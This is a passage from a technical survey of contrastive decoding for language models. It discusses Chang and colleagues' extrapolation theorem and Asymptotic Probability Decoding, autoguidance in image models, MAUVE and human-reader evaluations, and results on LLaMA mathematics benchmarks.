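| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 70 million | 3 | 1.33 | about 6.6 quadrillion |

Pythia is a family of openly released models from the research group EleutherAI. The last row shows that the lines cannot stay straight forever. Long before that point, any small error in a token's slope would outweigh everything else. Real results also do not keep improving as the hypothetical model grows. LLaMA-65B did worse on mathematics problems at β = 1 than at β = 0.5. The "430 billion" figure describes a larger LLaMA with the same training data, not a model as good as a newer one of that size.

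### Settings outside the theorem

The theorem requires τ to be above 1, but neither setting in the original experiments meets this condition. At τ = 1, which Li and colleagues used for OPT, the factor 1 − 1/τ is zero and the hypothetical size is infinite. This leaves s_exp − s_ama, which equals b times a constant under the straight-line assumption. The method then ranks the admissible tokens only by how fast their scores rise with model size, regardless of how likely they are to begin with.

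At τ = 0.5, the GPT-2 setting, the algebra still holds, but the factor becomes −1. For GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 small, the size formula gives 1.5 billion × 15⁻², or about 7 million parameters. Taken literally, the method picks the admissible token that would have the lowest probability under a model of that size, which is far smaller than the amateur. This avoids the tendencies of small models, much as Li and colleagues first described, and involves no larger model. Chang and colleagues concede that their theory can't explain why a low τ helps in some creative writing. The best-known evidence on stories and news therefore neither supports nor contradicts the theorem.

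### What the theorem explains

The theorem accounts for several earlier findings in the range it covers. Chang and colleagues suggest that the best τ differs between tasks because straight lines fit some tasks worse than others, and those tasks need a higher τ and a shorter extrapolation. The theorem also gives a reason to choose a much smaller amateur. Any two sizes would work if the lines were perfectly straight, but real logits scatter around the trend, so the slope between two models of similar size mostly reflects that scatter.

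This also explains the preference for models from one family. If the amateur was trained on different texts from the expert, the subtraction extrapolates that difference along with the effect of size. Chang and colleagues give the example of an amateur that mentions Biden much more often than Trump, relative to the expert. Contrastive decoding would then favor Trump, even in a sentence about who was president from 2020 to 2024. This can't be the full explanation, though, because Li and colleagues got good results from GPT-J and GPT-2 small, which do not share training data.

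### Obvious blindness

Linear extrapolation does the most harm when the small model already gives the right answer a high probability. Chang and colleagues give the example of a question about which animals fly, with clues that point to bees. Both models rate "Bees" as the likeliest answer. The large model also gives some probability to other answers, such as "Invertebrates", which the small model rates as very unlikely. The probability of "Invertebrates" therefore rises proportionally far more between the two models, and the subtraction moves it into first place. It is a poor answer, since many invertebrates can't fly. Chang and colleagues call this failure "obvious blindness".

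Suppose, to illustrate how this happens with invented numbers, that the amateur gives "Bees" a probability of 0.5 and "Invertebrates" 0.002, and that the expert gives them 0.6 and 0.08. "Invertebrates" passes the constraint because 0.08 is more than a tenth of 0.6. At β = 1, "Bees" scores 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 and "Invertebrates" scores 0.08 × 40 = 3.2. A person looking at the four probabilities would expect a larger model to give "Bees" a little over 0.6 and "Invertebrates" perhaps 0.1. Extrapolating the logits is misleading here because the increase from 0.002 to 0.08 is very large on a logarithmic scale, and the line continues it at the same rate. At β = 0.5, "Bees" still scores higher, 0.66 to 0.51.

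Chang and colleagues also observed the effect in real models. They gave Pythia the phrase "President of the United States Joe Biden", whose tokens even the smallest model can mostly predict. At τ = 1, subtraction gave the right token a probability close to zero at every position. At τ = 2, its probability was still far from the values from actual Pythia models. This is the clearest evidence against the extrapolation account as a literal description, since no larger Pythia model would fail to complete "United States". The plausibility constraint limits this error when the expert is nearly certain, but not when a second candidate remains above the cutoff.

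### Asymptotic Probability Decoding

The remedy in the 2024 paper is to extrapolate probabilities instead of logits, along a curve that levels off. Asymptotic Probability Decoding, or APD, uses the models between the amateur and the expert as well. For Pythia, that makes seven sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The curve for each token is

p(s) = p_∞ + A · e^(−B(s − D))

where s is now the log of the model's size, and A, B and D are positive numbers fitted to the token. (The method holds the exponent at zero for sizes below D.) As s grows, the last term fades and the probability settles at p_∞, the value for an infinitely large model. For a token whose probability rises with size, the method fits the same falling curve to 1 − p.

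Running seven models for every token would be too slow, so Chang and colleagues fine-tune the amateur until the ordinary subtraction, expert minus new amateur, yields roughly the levelled-off probabilities. Because there is no true value of p_∞ to train on, the subtraction gives a candidate value, and a small auxiliary network looks for a curve that ends there and passes near the probabilities observed at the real sizes. If no such curve exists, training adjusts the amateur to give a different candidate. A second loss term penalizes curves that run above the expert's actual probability, and a third keeps the amateur's logits near their old values. Without the third term, the amateur learned to output only zeros, which left the expert's distribution unchanged.

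Training used only one million lines of Wikipedia. After training, APD takes no more compute to run than ordinary contrastive decoding.

### Results on factual text

Chang and colleagues first tested APD on FactualityPrompts, a benchmark that gives a model true and false sentences from Wikipedia to continue. It counts how many names in the continuation are missing from the relevant Wikipedia pages and how many sentences those pages support. The expert was Pythia 6.9B or OPT 6.7B. The expert and the smaller model both received the full prompt, so they differed only in size. The table gives percentages for nucleus sampling limited to the top 20 tokens. Subtraction and APD used p = 0.6, while the experts alone used p = 0.8 (Pythia) and p = 1 (OPT).

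| Model and method | Unsupported names (lower is better) | Supported sentences | Distinct word pairs | Severely repetitive texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B alone | 43.28 | 5.40 | 29.73 | 1.26 |
| Pythia, plain subtraction | 40.93 | 6.02 | 39.58 | 1.48 |
| Pythia, APD | 40.00 | 6.58 | 38.81 | 2.72 |
| OPT 6.7B alone | 34.33 | 10.70 | 31.29 | 2.93 |
| OPT, plain subtraction | 35.96 | 11.66 | 36.12 | 2.49 |
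| OPT, APD | 32.29 | 13.38 | 36.99 | 5.15 |

Text generated with APD contained fewer unsupported claims than text generated with plain subtraction, at about the same diversity. The gain was about 1 point for Pythia and 3.7 for OPT. Subtraction helped OPT much less than Pythia, and Chang and colleagues infer that the straight-line assumption holds less well for OPT. But APD produced about twice as many severely repetitive texts, and repetition was the fault that contrastive decoding was designed to fix. A levelling-off curve returns probability to the obvious next word, which is the repeated word when the text is in a loop.

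Paid readers with access to search engines rated the factuality of 150 continuations from Pythia on a five-point scale. The average rating was 1.82 for plain sampling, 2.00 for subtraction and 2.07 for APD. With REAL, a more elaborate rule for cutting off unlikely tokens, the averages were 2.16 for subtraction and 2.31 for APD. Agreement between pairs of readers was low, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.39, and the researchers warn that the results may be unstable.

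In short stories, where a surprising word may do no harm, APD had no clear advantage over subtraction. In comparisons with ordinary nucleus sampling, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose subtraction 57.3% of the time and APD 54.6% of the time when the models were Pythia. With OPT, it chose subtraction 52.6% of the time and APD 54.6%.

### Results on question answering

The other test measured how much probability each method gave to the correct answer, reported as perplexity, where lower is better. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. CommonsenseQA, QASC, ARC and SocialIQA contain questions on everyday knowledge, science and social situations.

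| Dataset | Pythia 6.9B | Subtraction | APD | Pythia 12B | OPT 6.7B | Subtraction | APD | OPT 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.19 | 2.39 | 2.41 | 2.40 | 2.30 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.38 | 6.18 | 5.88 | 8.14 | 9.12 | 7.23 | 7.34 | 9.31 |
| QASC with supporting facts | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 4.78 | 4.99 | 5.04 | 4.99 | 6.46 |
| QASC, question only | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 | 7.61 | 8.09 | 7.93 | 7.91 | 8.32 |
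| ARC | 4.43 | 4.38 | 4.31 | 4.06 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 4.70 | 4.76 |
| SocialIQA | 8.44 | 7.60 | 7.38 | 7.90 | 7.26 | 6.67 | 6.69 | 9.14 |

For Pythia, APD beat the real 12-billion-parameter model on three of the six tests, and plain subtraction beat it on two. But Chang and colleagues tried 19 settings of τ for both subtraction and APD and reported the one that did best on each task's test questions, an advantage the unmodified models didn't have. The comparison also left out questions whose answer was not among the expert's 20 most likely tokens. Perplexity changed much more than accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, APD lowered Pythia's perplexity by 30% but raised its accuracy only from 65.8% to 68.5%. The methods mainly changed how much probability the right answer received and had less effect on whether it ranked first.

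The two versions of QASC offer the best test of obvious blindness, because one adds the relevant facts to the prompt, which makes the question easy even for a small model. For Pythia, APD and subtraction were level without the facts, but APD was far better with them (5.02 against 5.69). This is what we would expect if subtraction mainly mishandles answers the amateur already gets right. OPT shows the same pattern, but very faintly.

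OPT poses a different problem for the theory. OPT 13B did worse than OPT 6.7B on five of the six tests, so extrapolating from OPT's smaller sizes does not predict the next real model. On four of those five tests, subtraction improved on the 6.7B model even though the larger model did worse. Chang and colleagues suspect differences in training, such as batch size or data order. In a third family, Qwen1.5, the smallest amateur was only eight times smaller than the expert, and plain subtraction slightly raised perplexity on all six tests.

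A further experiment by Chang and colleagues casts doubt on the extrapolation itself. They fitted the curves directly while the models ran, without fine-tuning the amateur. If APD works because it uses levelled-off probabilities, this should have captured much of the benefit. It made little difference: Pythia's perplexity on CommonsenseQA went from 8.38 to 8.25, compared with 5.88 for full APD. The researchers attribute this to noise in the individual curves, which fine-tuning over many examples would smooth out. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much of APD's advantage comes from the shape of the curve and how much from training the amateur to be a better model to subtract. Fitting the same kind of curve to logits produced less factual text, which supports using probabilities.

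### Are logits linear in log size?

The theorem depends on each token's logit changing linearly with the log of model size, but no published study appears to have plotted individual tokens' logits this way. The closest evidence concerns loss, which for a single token is its negative log-probability.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) tracks the loss on about 10 million tokens across the Pythia family. The loss on most tokens improves more or less gradually at several sizes, but on some it drops abruptly at one size. Each size was trained only once, so some of the abrupt drops may be due to chance.

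In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Beyond Tokens*, trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. They described each token's loss with an S-shaped curve that has a high plateau, a fairly sudden drop and a low plateau. Adding up the curves reproduced the smooth fall in average loss as model size increases. The average therefore falls smoothly because the losses of different tokens drop at different model sizes, not because each token's loss falls steadily.

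Such curves are hard to reconcile with linear logits, even though they describe losses. If every logit changed linearly with size, the slope of a token's loss would be the probability-weighted average slope of all the logits, minus the slope of that token's logit. As size increases, probability moves towards tokens whose logits have higher slopes, so the average can only go up. A falling loss would therefore fall fastest at the start and then flatten out, and could never stay level and then drop, as the S-shaped curve does.

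This evidence is indirect, because Wang and colleagues chose the S-shape as a convenient summary without claiming that it is exact, and their clearest plots of single tokens show progress during training rather than across model sizes. Still, the S-shape offers a natural explanation of obvious blindness. The drop for "Bees" ends before the amateur's size, so the two models agree on it. The drop for "Invertebrates" falls somewhere between the amateur and the expert, and the straight line keeps falling after the curve has levelled off. For a token that only a still larger model would learn, both models are on the high plateau, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

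### The parallel in image models

A version of the same method works for images, where researchers have examined its conditions more closely. A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, with a network that predicts the clean image at each one. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, ran a good network and a poor one side by side and combined their predictions:

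D = w · D_good + (1 − w) · D_poor

With w = 1 + β, this is O'Brien and Lewis's formula applied to predicted images. Karras and colleagues call it autoguidance and note its resemblance to contrastive decoding.

An explanation from image generation attributes the effect to errors that the two models share, not to a trend in size. Training penalizes a model severely for giving a real image almost no probability, so a model with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely and covers regions with no good images. A weaker model spreads it even more widely. The ratio of the strong model's probability to the weak model's is therefore highest near real images and falls with distance, so moving towards a higher ratio brings the output closer to real images. This works only if the weak model makes the same mistakes as the strong one, but larger. Language models similarly give too much probability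 to their tail of unlikely tokens, although in text the plausibility constraint already removes most of that tail.

To test the idea, Karras and colleagues damaged a good image model and measured the results by FID, a distance between sets of generated and real images. The undamaged model had an FID of 2.56. Randomly disabling 5% of the network's units raised it to 4.98, and disabling 10% raised it to 15.00. Guiding the 5% model with the 10% model brought the FID back to 2.55. Using two levels of added input noise instead gave much the same result. But when one model had disabled units and the other had added noise, guidance did not help at all. For language models, this implies that an amateur must share the expert's faults as well as be worse.

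Karras and colleagues also tested the effects of the guide's size and training separately. With an undamaged model, the best guide was both smaller and less trained, and it lowered the FID from 2.56 to 1.34. A full-size guide with one-sixteenth of the training reached 1.51, while a smaller guide with full training reached 2.13. Reducing the guide's training therefore helped more than reducing its size, which is some evidence against theories that model size is what matters. They left a formal proof of when the method works to future work.

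Later papers disagree about what makes a suitable weak model. Karras and colleagues had no success with artificially damaged copies of a normal model. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) nevertheless proposes making such a copy by randomly disabling units during image generation, arguing that a thinned version of a network must share its limitations. *Stochastic Self-Guidance for Training-Free Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise uses parts of the main network as the weak model, because a less trained version of a large model is seldom available. *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* (2026) expresses the methods in one extrapolation formula and divides them into those that weaken the model and those that withhold the prompt or label, two approaches that Li and colleagues combined.

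*SWIFT* (2026) applies the extrapolation during training, so the weak model is not needed afterwards. After this training, one image model's best strength for a related kind of guidance fell from 1.78 to 1.20 (1 normally means no guidance), and its best FID improved slightly, from 1.04 to 0.99. The network had apparently learned much of the correction. So at least part of the difference between a weak model and a strong one is a systematic error that a model can learn to avoid. Chang and colleagues similarly suggest training a language model to predict the levelled-off probabilities directly.

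*How to Guide Your Language Flow* (Dilip, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the recent work closest to language. It studies diffusion models that write text by refining all the tokens together instead of one after another. The weak model is a small network attached to an early layer of the main model, and it adds only a few percent to the computation. In the largest model tested of one type, using it lowered the output's perplexity, measured by GPT-2 Large, from 38 to 23 with equally varied vocabulary.

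Dilip and colleagues also tried earlier versions of the main model as the guide. Guidance worked only with versions from the first phase of training, when the variety of words in the output was still low, and failed with versions saved after it had risen sharply. This result fits the view that the weak model must exaggerate a particular fault, here a narrow and repetitive vocabulary, and is hard to explain as linear extrapolation across model sizes. They still describe the mechanism behind autoguidance as "currently poorly understood".

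## Experiments on open-ended text, scored by metrics and by readers

A continuation of a news story or novel has no single correct answer to compare it with, so in 2022 Li and colleagues evaluated contrastive decoding with three automatic measures and paid readers. Within weeks, another team ran its own study, in which readers preferred a method that needs only one model to contrastive decoding.

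### Three automatic measures

Diversity measures how little a text repeats itself. It is the product of three fractions, one each for runs of two, three and four tokens. Each fraction is the number of different runs in the text divided by the total number of runs. In the stories that GPT-2 XL wrote with contrastive decoding, 12.8% of the two-token runs were repeats, as were 3.7% of the three-token runs and 1.3% of the four-token runs. The diversity was therefore 0.872 × 0.963 × 0.987, or 0.83.

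The diversity score doesn't measure meaning. When Li and colleagues removed the plausibility constraint, the output was gibberish but had a perfect diversity of 1.0. A higher score also doesn't always mean that the text is more like human writing. *Decoding Decoded* (2024) reports a diversity of about 0.93 for human text, and some samplers exceed that.

MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones. GPT-2 Large turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. MAUVE then groups the embeddings into clusters and compares how the human and machine texts are spread across them. A score near 1 means that the two sets are spread almost identically. *MAUVE* (2021), the paper that introduced the measure, reports that it agrees with human judgment and picks up differences between decoding methods that older measures detected poorly. According to *MAUVE Scores for Generative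 Models* (2022), its correlation with readers' views of how human a text seems is 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.810 for a simpler measure based on perplexity.

MAUVE also largely misses errors at the start or in the middle of a text, because the embedding comes from the last token. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, replaced ten consecutive tokens in human-written Wikipedia passages with random ones. This cut the MAUVE score from 0.961 to 0.005 when the random tokens were at the end of a passage, but only to 0.898 when they were in the middle and 0.949 when they were at the start. With embeddings from another model, RoBERTa, the score collapsed wherever the error was. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) adds that the clusters reflect changes in syntax and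 coherence but not several kinds of surface change.

Li and colleagues measured coherence as the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the prompt and the continuation, which is 1 when they point the same way. A text can score well by repeating the same relevant point. Greedy decoding, which loops, beat nucleus sampling on coherence in all three kinds of text.

### Scores in 2022

Li and colleagues took the first 32 words of passages from Wikinews, Wikipedia and a collection of books, and generated 256 more tokens with each method. The experts were GPT-2 XL and the 6.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OPT. The table gives some of the results.

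| Model and method | Diversity: news | Wikipedia | Stories | MAUVE: news | Wikipedia | Stories | Coherence: news | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, greedy | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 XL, nucleus | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 XL, contrastive decoding | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
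| OPT-13B, nucleus | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| OPT-13B, contrastive decoding | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

(The Wikipedia figures for OPT-13B with nucleus sampling come from the paper's appendix. The main table seems to have swapped them with those of another sampler, since only the appendix figures match the repetition rates printed beside them.)

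Contrastive decoding had the highest MAUVE and coherence of any method tested in every column. Its lead in coherence is large, though part of it comes from leaving the prompt out of the amateur model's input. Its lead over nucleus sampling in MAUVE is only 0.02 to 0.05. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* reports that readers found text from GPT-2 XL with plain sampling more human than text from the smaller GPT-2 Medium with nucleus sampling, even though the GPT-2 XL text had a lower MAUVE score by a similar margin (0.908 versus 0.936).

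Contrastive decoding was weakest on stories, with a diversity of 0.83 for GPT-2 XL against 0.94 for nucleus sampling. The gap was smaller for OPT-13B, and Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the method would keep improving as experts grew. Two model families are weak evidence for that, especially as the GPT-2 experiments gave the subtracted term twice the weight. Within OPT, going from 6.7 billion to 13 billion parameters raised story diversity only from 0.87 to 0.89.

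### What readers preferred

The readers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 20 of 60 candidates passed a qualifying round. Those who passed compared two continuations of the same prompt for fluency (whether the text was grammatical and natural) and coherence (whether it stayed on the prompt's topic). For each quality, they chose the better continuation or said that the two were similar.

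The table shows the percentage of verdicts that favored contrastive decoding and the percentage that favored nucleus sampling. The rest were ties. An asterisk marks a result where the verdicts for contrastive decoding significantly outnumbered all the others, ties included.

| Text and model | Coherence: contrastive decoding | Coherence: nucleus | Fluency: contrastive decoding | Fluency: nucleus |
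|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, GPT-2 XL | 70.8* | 25.0 | 58.3* | 29.7 |
| News, OPT-13B | 58.5* | 19.5 | 51.8 | 35.9 |
| Wikipedia, GPT-2 XL | 71.4* | 20.2 | 54.8 | 36.9 |
| Wikipedia, OPT-13B | 55.6 | 24.2 | 41.9 | 38.4 |
| Stories, GPT-2 XL | 63.6* | 31.8 | 40.4 | 49.0 |
| Stories, OPT-13B | 61.6* | 28.3 | 44.9 | 25.8 |

On average, readers preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. The coherence result was significant in five of the six settings, under a strict test that counted ties against contrastive decoding. In the sixth, Wikipedia with OPT-13B, readers still preferred contrastive decoding more than twice as often. The fluency result was significant only for news from GPT-2 XL, and readers of that model's stories leaned towards nucleus sampling. The study is therefore good evidence that contrastive decoding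 keeps text on its subject, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the prose.

Readers also compared contrastive decoding with typical decoding, a sampler that favors tokens about as surprising as the model expects the next one to be. They preferred it 6.4 times as often as typical decoding for coherence and 3.5 times as often for fluency. These figures are averages of six ratios, and a few lopsided settings inflate them. Pooling the verdicts lowers the coherence ratio to 4.8. The coherence result was again significant in five settings, and the fluency result in three.

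Nucleus sampling had turned the encyclopedia entry on a Sonic the Hedgehog game into an email, but with contrastive decoding, GPT-2 XL kept to the game and to the flat third-person style of an encyclopedia. It described a level editor, an expansion pack and a PC version, then listed features that the game shares with others in the series. It also wrongly called this 1991 game a spiritual successor to *Sonic 3 & Knuckles*, which came out in 1994. Readers were not asked about accuracy, and Chang and colleagues' later tests on factual text found a small gain for Pythia and a mixed result for OPT.

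### Why the score favors human text

For Wikipedia, the expert's average log-probability per token is highest for repetitive text (−0.79), lower for sampled text (−2.93) and lowest for human text (−3.20). The contrastive score reverses that order, averaging 0.62 for human text, 0.59 for sampled text and 0.21 for repetitive text. These averages support the method independently of beam search, the readers and MAUVE, because they describe text that already existed.

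However, this test doesn't show that the text with the highest contrast is like human text. Li and colleagues found that human text has a higher contrast than repetitive text, but a search for the highest contrast may well find text that scores above all the repetitive, sampled and human text they tested. Searching for the text with the highest plain probability fails in the same way.

### Contrastive search

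Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, compared the method with contrastive search, which Su had helped to develop. At each step, contrastive search takes the few tokens that its single model finds most probable, five or six in this study, and gives each a score:

score(x) = (1 − w) · p(x) − w · (greatest similarity between x and any earlier token)

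The similarity is again a cosine, this time between the model's internal representations of tokens in context. Su and Xu set the weight w to 0.6. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a token continuing a loop has a probability of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.95, while a fresh token has 0.15 and 0.5. The loop token scores 0.24 − 0.57 = −0.33 and the fresh one scores 0.06 − 0.30 = −0.24, so the method chooses the fresh token. It penalizes repetition directly, whereas contrastive decoding relies on the amateur being more repetitive than the expert.

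Four native English speakers from a grading company compared contrastive search with contrastive decoding on 150 prompts, with GPT-2 XL as the main model. They chose the text that seemed more likely to have been written by a person, considering its coherence, fluency and informativeness. Each cell below gives the figure for contrastive search first.

| Text | Readers' choice | MAUVE | Coherence by Li and colleagues' formula | Coherence by Su and Xu's formula |
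|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 68.5% / 29.5% | 0.84 / 0.92 | 0.62 / 0.69 | −1.39 / −2.16 |
| Wikipedia | 65.0% / 33.0% | 0.78 / 0.91 | 0.59 / 0.69 | −1.56 / −2.19 |
| Stories | 67.0% / 32.0% | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.64 | −1.61 / −2.09 |

Readers preferred contrastive search to contrastive decoding by about two to one in every domain, but contrastive decoding had much higher MAUVE scores. Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE does not reflect human preferences accurately. Their examples suggest one reason. A contrastive-decoding passage about the Korean War breaks down into the words "company" and "platoon" and ends as a long string of "company". A story breaks down into repetitions of "I". Su and Xu computed MAUVE on only the first 128 of the 256 tokens, as they say Li and colleagues had done, so a loop in the second half does not affect the score. They picked these examples to make a point, and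 the average diversity of 0.86 to 0.92 shows that most of the texts were not this repetitive. Still, contrastive decoding can end in the repetition it was meant to prevent, and the plausibility constraint probably contributes by preserving loops that are already well established.

The two papers also disagree about coherence, because they use the word for different things. Su and Xu define it as the average log-probability of the continuation given the prompt, as measured by OPT-2.7B. This measure rewards predictable text, and greedy decoding scores best, between −0.34 and −0.47. Such a measure can even favor random text over real text. When He et al. strung together common four-word phrases at random, GPT-2 Large gave the result a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real Wikipedia text. *Decoding Decoded* puts human text at about −2.74 on Su and Xu's scale. If the aim is to resemble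 human text, contrastive decoding comes closer than contrastive search, whose supposed advantage is a departure from human writing.

Li and colleagues reported a diversity of 0.88 and a MAUVE of 0.78 for the contrastive search baseline on stories, but Su and Xu could not reproduce those numbers and got 0.93 and 0.85 in their own run. Each team found its own method better, but the reader studies do not contradict each other. Li and colleagues' readers compared contrastive decoding with samplers and judged mainly whether the text stayed on topic. Su and Xu's graders gave one overall verdict, so a passage that repeated "company company" would fail even if its opening was relevant.

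Garces Arias, Rodemann and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Search*, found another case where readers' judgments differed from MAUVE scores. They reused the 2022 texts and scores and tested new variants of contrastive search. One variant had a higher MAUVE score than the standard version in all three domains, but five native speakers found the standard version more coherent in 48% of comparisons and the variant more coherent in only 16%. The readers did not evaluate contrastive decoding.

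### Tests on Llama 2

The largest later comparison is *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It tested 14 methods on both the base model of Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and the chat model, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives MAUVE scores for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

| Method | Base: news | Base: Wikipedia | Base: books | Chat: news | Chat: Wikipedia | Chat: books |
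|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Nucleus | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Contrastive search | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

For the base model, contrastive decoding did worse than nucleus sampling on all three kinds of text, the reverse of the 2022 result. But Shi and colleagues used a somewhat different method, O'Brien and Lewis's formula with β no higher than 0.9, which subtracts far less than the formula used for GPT-2. Their amateur model, TinyLlama, was also trained on different data from Llama 2. With a 70-billion-parameter base model, contrastive decoding was slightly ahead on news, 0.95 to 0.93. The chat results are erratic. Contrastive decoding's MAUVE on news was 0.74 at 7 billion parameters, 0.98 at 13 billion and 0.82 at 70 billion,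 so small differences between methods probably mean little.

Contrastive decoding did best on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to users' instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. With contrastive decoding, the 7-billion-parameter chat model won 81.2% of comparisons, the highest of the 14 methods, against 78.0% with nucleus sampling and 76.4% with greedy decoding. But Shi and colleagues chose the best β for each dataset. With one setting for all tasks, the chat model's average performance fell by about 3% and the base model's by about 9%. Contrastive decoding also took about 1.4 times as long as greedy decoding, compared with 1.5 to 2 times for contrastive search.

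Follow-up studies have often used the same older models. Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025), in *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation*, subtracted several amateurs at once, each chosen for a different fault. They report better fluency, coherence and diversity than with one amateur, but they again tested GPT-2 XL and OPT on the same three kinds of text.

### Repetition in instruction-tuned models

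Shi and colleagues found far fewer repetitions in the instruction-tuned chat model than in the base model, even under greedy decoding, and suggest that cleaner training data is one cause. The chat model also concentrates its probability on far fewer tokens, which leaves any decoding method less to choose from. On news, the entropy of its predictions, which measures how widely they spread over the possible tokens, was 0.52, compared with 2.37 for the base model.

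The fault survives in several places:

- **Reasoning models.** The loops that Pipis and colleagues recorded under greedy decoding were common in Qwen and Phi-4 reasoning models but rare in some instruction-tuned models from the same families. Harder problems produced more of them. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest contest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest.
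- **Models used without a chat format.** In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 6.8% of outputs degenerated into repetition. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen.
- **Pruned models,** which have had parts removed to make them cheaper to run. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports loops in 26.6% of outputs under greedy decoding and 5.9% under sampling. Changing only the two tokens where a loop began cut these rates to 10.8% and 0.7%, which fits the idea that a decoding method has to act before the loop takes hold.
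- **Base models.** *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still needed a remedy for repetitive and broken output when generating stories from base models, and used contrastive search.

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes loops that also occur in commercial systems using greedy decoding. But an ordinary chat model with sampling rarely needs a second model to prevent them. Many of the newer contrastive methods in the survey by Wang and colleagues are designed for other purposes, such as making answers safer or making the model attend more closely to a supplied document.

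### Reader studies since 2024

No published reader study appears to have tested two-model contrastive decoding on an instruction-tuned model. Studies of other decoding methods suggest that any preference would be hard to detect. In *Top-H Decoding* (2025), 14 doctoral students rated stories that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated with three samplers. At a temperature of 1, the average ratings differed by at most 0.64 on a ten-point scale, which is less than the margins of 0.8 to 0.9 that the paper gives for most of those averages.

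*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) reexamined a reader study of min-p, the plausibility constraint used on its own. The original paper reported that readers favored min-p, but the readers' written comments showed that more of them had preferred basic sampling. Other researchers now evaluate samplers without readers. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), for example, had a language model choose between each sampler's answers and those from greedy decoding on 500 prompts.

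Judgments of a text also depend on who reads it. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, analyzed 101 people's judgments of 1,471 stories by humans and machines. Most non-experts cared about readability and rich vocabulary, while most experts cared about thematic development and rhetorical variety. The 2022 studies of contrastive decoding relied on crowd workers and hired graders, and asked mostly about the kinds of qualities that non-experts notice.

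## Benchmark tests of reasoning, recall and translation

A mathematics problem has a known answer, so researchers can score a decoding method on it without judging the prose. In 2023, O'Brien and Lewis ran contrastive decoding on 17 tests with known answers. Their experts were LLaMA base models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, and their amateur was the unreleased model with 1.5 billion. For most tests that required a written solution, the prompt included eight worked examples, which lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Unless noted otherwise, the results below use greedy decoding with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5.

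### School mathematics

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. The table gives the percentage of these problems that each expert solved at four contrast strengths.

| Expert | β = 0 (expert alone) | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| LLaMA 13B | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA 30B | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
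| LLaMA 65B | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

At β = 0.5, every expert improved by 3 to 8 points. The test has 1,319 problems, so the larger gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The largest expert gained 6.7 points at β = 0.25 but lost 6.4 at β = 1, while the smaller experts still scored 0.3 to 6.8 points higher at β = 1 than they did alone. A wide gap between the two models produces larger ratios, so the same β changes the expert's choices more.

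The score of 57.7% put LLaMA-65B just ahead of the published figures for GPT-3.5 (57.1%), Llama 2 (56.8%) and PaLM-540B (56.5%), a Google model eight times its size. The margins are about a percentage point, and 57.7% is the best result from several settings. The other models could also have used an amateur, and Llama 2 70B later reached 63.9% with one.

Results on other tests with written reasoning were less consistent. Each cell gives the expert's score alone and then with contrastive decoding.

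| Test | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (word problems) | 40.2 → 39.7 | 49.0 → 52.0 | 60.1 → 62.5 | 67.2 → 71.9 |
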